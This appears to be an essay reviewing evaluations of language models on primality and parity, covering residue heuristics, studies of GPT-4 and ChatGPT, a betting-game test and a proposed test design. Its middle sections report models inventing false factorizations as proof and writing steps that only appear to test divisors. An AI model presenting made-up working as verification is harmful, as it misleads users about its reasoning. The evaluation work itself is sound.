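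Lupyan argues that people only approximate such rules and never fully ignore the other features of what they are judging. The same could be true of language models, whose judgments about numbers also mix relevant and irrelevant features. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of numbers up to 999 and asked how similar the two numbers in each pair were. Numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in their answers, and the number of digits one would have to change, add or remove to turn one number into the other explained about 21%. Telling the models to treat the numbers as integers reduced the influence of the digits but didn't remove it.

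That experiment didn't test parity, and the probing results make a human-style mistake about 798 less likely in some models. Llama-3-8B has a single token for 798, and a probe can perfectly separate its tokens for even and odd numbers. If the model still classified 798 as odd more often than 468, the cause would probably be how later layers use the embedding. Numbers like these, which share a last digit but differ in the parity of their other digits, would be useful in any parity test because they could reveal a bias towards "odd" that overall accuracy would not show.

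## Behavioural tests of primality guesses

In 2023, two research groups tested OpenAI's models on primality by asking only about primes, so the right answer was always "yes". Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, picked 500 primes at random between 1,000 and 20,000 and asked questions such as "Is 9677 a prime number?" They chose primes because a model that wrongly answers "no" tends to name factors, which are easy to check.

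Across this and two other sets of questions, GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) about 98%. They usually explained the answer afterwards. ChatGPT got 339 of the 500 primes wrong (67.8%) and GPT-4 got 374 wrong (74.8%).

### What a good guesser would have scored

A reasoner who knows only a number's size and last digit would have got all 500 wrong. The probability that a number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 is prime falls from 36% near 1,000 to 25% near 20,000, so the better guess is always "no". Knowing more residues helps only for the smaller numbers in the range. The table applies the earlier thresholds to the 2,094 primes between 1,000 and 20,000.

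| Primes ruled out as divisors | Answers "prime" below about | Share of these primes called composite |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 148 | 100% |
| 2, 3, 5 | 1,800 | 95% |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 6,300 | 69% |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 15,000 | 24% |

An error rate of 68% or 75% is therefore not in itself a sign of bad guessing, since both models did about as well as someone who can test perfectly for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7. The match is probably a coincidence, because a model that answered "no" at random to seven numbers in ten would get the same score. The size of the misjudged numbers could distinguish the two methods, because someone testing divisibility would make errors only on numbers above 6,300.

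### The invented factors

The models' explanations are much harder to defend than their verdicts. If a number has a 30% chance of being prime, "no" can be the better guess, but a factorization is presented as a proof. Zhang and colleagues print these three explanations from GPT-4.

| Prime | Claimed factors | Actual product |
|---|---|---|
| 9,677 | 13 × 745 | 9,685 |
| 10,733 | 3 × 3,577 | 10,731 |
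| 9,791 | 13 × 751 | 9,763 |

The products are close in size, but all three have the wrong last digit. Multiplying 3 by 5 is enough to reject the first. The digit sum of 10,733 is 14, which rules out 3 as a factor. Three printed examples don't show how often this happens, but Zhang and colleagues released their data, so someone could count. If the first factor ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the second factor's last digit were chosen at random from the same four, the product would end correctly a quarter of the time. A much higher rate would suggest that the model uses last digits even when it makes up factors.

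In a separate session, Zhang and colleagues asked each model whether the prime was divisible by the factors it had named. GPT-4 rejected its own claim in 346 of 374 cases, and ChatGPT in 125 of 339. They call this pattern *snowballing*. After writing "No", the model continues with a claim consistent with that answer, even if it would reject the same claim when asked about it separately.

This follow-up has the same flaw as the original test. The numbers are all prime, so "no" is the right answer to every question about a proposed factor. GPT-4's 92.5% may partly reflect the habit of answering "no" that made it fail the first time. Including some true factors would have settled this. ChatGPT's result can't come from such a habit, because the model usually accepted the false factors.

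When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", the errors fell to 2 of 500 for ChatGPT and 37 of 500 for GPT-4.

The product of false factors can also have the right residues by accident. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) examines the false claim that 10463 = 103 × 101. The true product is 10403, which is off by 60 and therefore has the correct residues modulo 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. Sun and colleagues trace the claim to learned associations between scattered pieces of the prompt and pieces of the answer, although the error alone might suggest that the model had tracked these residues. They build many new prompts around parts of the original and measure how often the same false output returns. The strings 10463 and 10403 differ in only one digit, so the error may reflect only a resemblance between strings.

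### GPT-4's apparent collapse

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Their first results again came from 500 primes. GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them as prime in March and 2.4% in June. Articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought these figures to a wide audience.

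Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suspected that the choice of numbers explained most of the fall in GPT-4's accuracy. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they added 500 composites from the same range. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime too, and the June version called nearly everything composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. They concluded that none of the four versions could test for primality, and that the change was in each model's default answer, probably because of fine-tuning.

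They used composites that were products of two primes with no factor below 30, to exclude shortcuts such as checking the last digit. This choice also prevents the test from detecting residue use. A reasoner that checked perfectly for every prime up to 29 would find no factor in any of the 1,000 numbers. Because about 70% of numbers in this range with no factor below 30 are prime, it would answer "prime" every time and get 50%, the same score as a model that always gives the same answer.

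Chen and colleagues later revised their study to include 500 composites drawn evenly from all those between 1,000 and 20,000. They also compared prompting for step-by-step reasoning with prompting for only "[Yes]" or "[No]".

| Model | Step-by-step prompt: March | June | Yes/no only: March | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.0% | 51.1% | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.6% | 76.2% | 50.5% | 60.4% |

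GPT-4's best score on this test, about 84%, is no better than it would get by calling a number prime whenever it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

The two versions of the study give a rough idea of which composites the March model recognised. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to reach 84.0% overall. That assumption is reasonable because the June model's score on the primes was 2.4% in both versions. The last-digit rule gets 67% of the composites right, and a rule that also checks for divisibility by 3 gets 82%. So the March model probably answered "prime" unless a number had an obvious small factor, rather than by default for every number, as the hard composites suggested.

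These answers came with written steps, but the steps often only appeared to test for divisors. For 19,997, the March model listed the primes up to 139 as possible divisors and then said that none of them worked, without dividing by any. For 4,323, it wrote that 3 was not a divisor because 4323 / 3 was "1441 with a remainder", although the quotient is exactly 1441. Still, the written steps must have helped somewhat, since the same model got only 59.6% when it answered at once.

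The 59.6% accuracy is well below what the last-digit rule would score, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored last digits. A reasoner who uses the last digit but expects primes in their natural proportions would call all 1,000 numbers composite and score 50%. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of them composite, and its replies averaged only 3.9 characters even with the step-by-step prompt. It may have had a sensible estimate of how rare primes are, or only a habit of answering "No", and accuracy cannot distinguish these two explanations.

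In slides from an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor listed prompt sensitivity, contamination (test items appearing in the training data) and whether a test measures what it claims to among the hard problems of evaluating language models. All three apply to testing models on primality. A useful test needs both primes and composites, and some composites should be easier than others to identify by a small divisor. The test should also record the model's probabilities as well as its answers.

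### Bets on a 1,024-sided die

Offering a model bets is another way to estimate its probabilities. An undated blog post, *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, asked several models to choose between two bets on one roll of a fair die with 1,024 sides. Bet A paid 50 if the die landed on a prime. Bet B paid a varying amount b if it didn't. The models had to reply with one letter and no reasoning.

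A player who gives primes probability p should be indifferent when 50p = b(1 − p). The payout at which a model switches bets therefore implies the probability

p = b / (50 + b).

There are 172 primes up to 1,024, so the correct probability is 16.8% and the switch should come when b is about 10.1.

Claude Sonnet 4 almost never gave up bet B, and its switching point implied a probability of around 0.01%. At that point, bet B pays 0.005 and is worth 0.004 on average, while bet A is worth 8.4. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 switched at payouts that implied too many primes, and Mistral Large's choices varied the most. But when asked directly for the probability, again without reasoning, all the models came close to the right answer. They may have recalled the prime number theorem, which gives 1/ln 1,024, or 14.4%.

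The bets are thus poor evidence of the models' estimates of how common primes are. To choose well, a model has to estimate the probability and compare two expected payouts in a single forward pass. A preference for the bet more likely to win would produce Sonnet 4's choices regardless of its estimate. The mismatch is still a fault if probabilities are treated as prices for bets.

This is one informal post, and it concerns a base rate rather than any particular number, so residues play no part in it. A small change to the test would include them: the tester could reveal the last digit before the model chooses. Of the 410 numbers up to 1,024 that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, 170 (41%) are prime. A model that used this information should keep choosing bet A until b reached about 35, and it should never choose bet A after an even digit other than 2.

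### Primes or multiples of 3

With small numbers, knowledge of primes is hard to distinguish from sensitivity to multiples of 3. This problem arose in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, which studies the numbers models choose when asked for a random one. The study calculates the exact probability a model gives each number. One analysis compares odd primes with odd non-primes, excluding multiples of 5, the two ends of the range and the model's most likely choice.

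For choices up to 30, the median instruction-tuned model gave a prime 2.1 times the probability of a non-prime. For choices up to 100, the ratio was 1.5. For models without instruction tuning, it was close to 1.1 in both ranges. A model that merely avoids multiples of 3 would give nearly the same figures, because the only non-primes left up to 30 are 9, 21 and 27, and 13 of the 16 left up to 100 are multiples of 3. The ratios therefore may not show that models favour primes or that tuning strengthens this tendency. Psychologists have suggested that people avoid multiples of 3 when they want a number to seem spontaneous, so models might also avoid them for reasons unrelated to primality.

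The study leaves the question open and recommends testing numbers up to 1,000, a range that includes 100 composites with no factor of 2, 3 or 5. Below 100 there are only three: 49, 77 and 91. Asking a model directly whether numbers are prime has the same problem, because a model that checks only for factors of 2, 3 and 5 would be wrong about just those three numbers between 10 and 100.

### Tests of newer models

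Most primality tests on later models have allowed written working. Rahman (2025), in *Large Language Models in Numberland*, gave 25 numbers to five chat assistants around the start of 2025 and asked them to show their steps. OpenAI's o1, which is trained to reason at length before answering, did well. The smaller o1-mini did about as well as the tested versions of Gemini, Claude and Copilot, which had no such training.

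The mistakes suggest that the assistants relied more on memory than on division. The most common mistakes involved large primes, but size made no difference for Mersenne primes, which have the form 2ᵖ − 1 and are famous enough to appear often in text. The assistants also frequently mistook composites of the same form, such as 2²⁹ − 1, for primes.

Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, list all 25 numbers. None is even or a multiple of 3, and the only multiple of 5 is 5 itself. Checking residues modulo 2, 3 and 5 would therefore not identify any of the composites, and checking modulo 7 would identify only 2²⁷ − 1. The scores therefore give no information about whether models use residues modulo small primes.

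No one seems to have published a test of immediate primality answers from models released in 2025 or 2026. Redwood Research's measurements cover general maths problems and compare models with human solving times that Claude Opus 4.5 estimated. Filler or repetition in the prompt could affect the results of a primality test. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a LessWrong post, Opus 4.5 answered 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems correctly without written working, and 51% when the prompt included filler, such as counting numbers, or repeated the problem many times.

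Filler adds no information about the problem, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. This could let the model check more divisors at once when judging primality. If so, filler should help with multiples of 7, 11 or 13 and make little difference to even numbers. A tester who doesn't keep prompt length constant could mistake this effect for a difference between numbers.

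### A test that separates the guessers

A discriminating test could simply ask about every whole number from 9,001 to 11,000. Two thousand short questions are manageable, and using all of them keeps primes in their natural proportion. The numbers fall into five groups:

- 1,200 numbers that are even or end in 5
- 266 multiples of 3 that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9
- 76 multiples of 7, but not of 3, with the same endings
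- 240 composites with no factor below 11
- 218 primes

The even numbers and multiples of 5 are a control. Without them, every number would end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and we couldn't distinguish a model that relied on the last digit from one that always gave the same answer.

The table shows the probability of "prime" that each kind of guesser should give if it weights its information correctly. The last column shows the average logarithmic penalty.

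| What the guesser uses | Even or ends in 5 | Multiples of 3 | Multiples of 7 | Other composites | Primes | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 0.497 |
| Last digit | 0% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 0.338 |
| Residues modulo 2, 3, 5 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 41% | 41% | 0.260 |
| Residues modulo 2, 3, 5, 7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48% | 48% | 0.229 |
| Complete memory of the primes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

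The first four would all answer "composite" to everything, so they differ only in their probabilities. Probabilities also reveal overconfidence. A model that gave every number a 1% chance of being prime would have a penalty of about 0.74 bits, which is worse than always giving the base rate, even though the accuracy would be the same.

To measure the probabilities, the tester would divide the model's probability of "yes" as the next word by the sum of its probabilities of "yes" and "no". The tester should also ask whether each number is composite, to detect a bias towards answering "no".

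Size and last digit could still affect the answers, so it helps to compare nearby numbers with the same last digit. A test can compare the prime 10,007 with 9,997 = 13 × 769, 9,987 = 3 × 3,329 and 9,947 = 7 × 1,421. All four end in 7 and lie within 60 of one another. A model that recognises multiples of 3 but not of 7 should give 9,987 a much lower probability of being prime than the other three.

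The percentages in the table depend on the model's prior probability that a number is prime. If training has set this prior at 50% for the numbers in such questions, the correct figures rise from 27% to 75% for the last digit, from 41% to 85% with 3 added, and from 48% to 88% with 7 added. The zeros remain zero, and groups that should have equal probabilities still should. Testers should therefore use the differences between groups to find out which residues a model uses, because the overall level of the probabilities reflects its prior.

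A model will have memorized only some primes. It may have memorized that 10,007 is prime, since it is the smallest five-digit prime, but nothing about most nearby numbers. It would then give some primes a probability near 100% and the others whatever probability their residues support, so the spread among primes is as important as the average. Repeating the test near a million would reduce the effect of memorization, because most six-digit numbers appear in text too rarely for a model to have memorized them.

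A model could also separate primes from the 240 harder composites by checking larger divisors. In that case, it should do best on multiples of 11 and 13 and get worse as the smallest prime factor grows. There is no reason to expect this pattern if the model relies on memory.

For Llama-3-8B, three-digit numbers would be the better choice, because the probing results lead to a definite prediction for them. Of the 240 three-digit numbers with no factor of 2, 3 or 5, 34 are multiples of 7 and 63 are other composites. Probes can't read the residue modulo 7 from this model's embeddings. If the model relies on the residues that probes can read and weights them correctly, it should give both groups of composites the same probability of being prime as it gives the primes, about 60%, which is the share of the 240 that are prime. If it gave the multiples of 7 a clearly lower probability, it would have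 to be using information the probes missed, such as memorized multiples.
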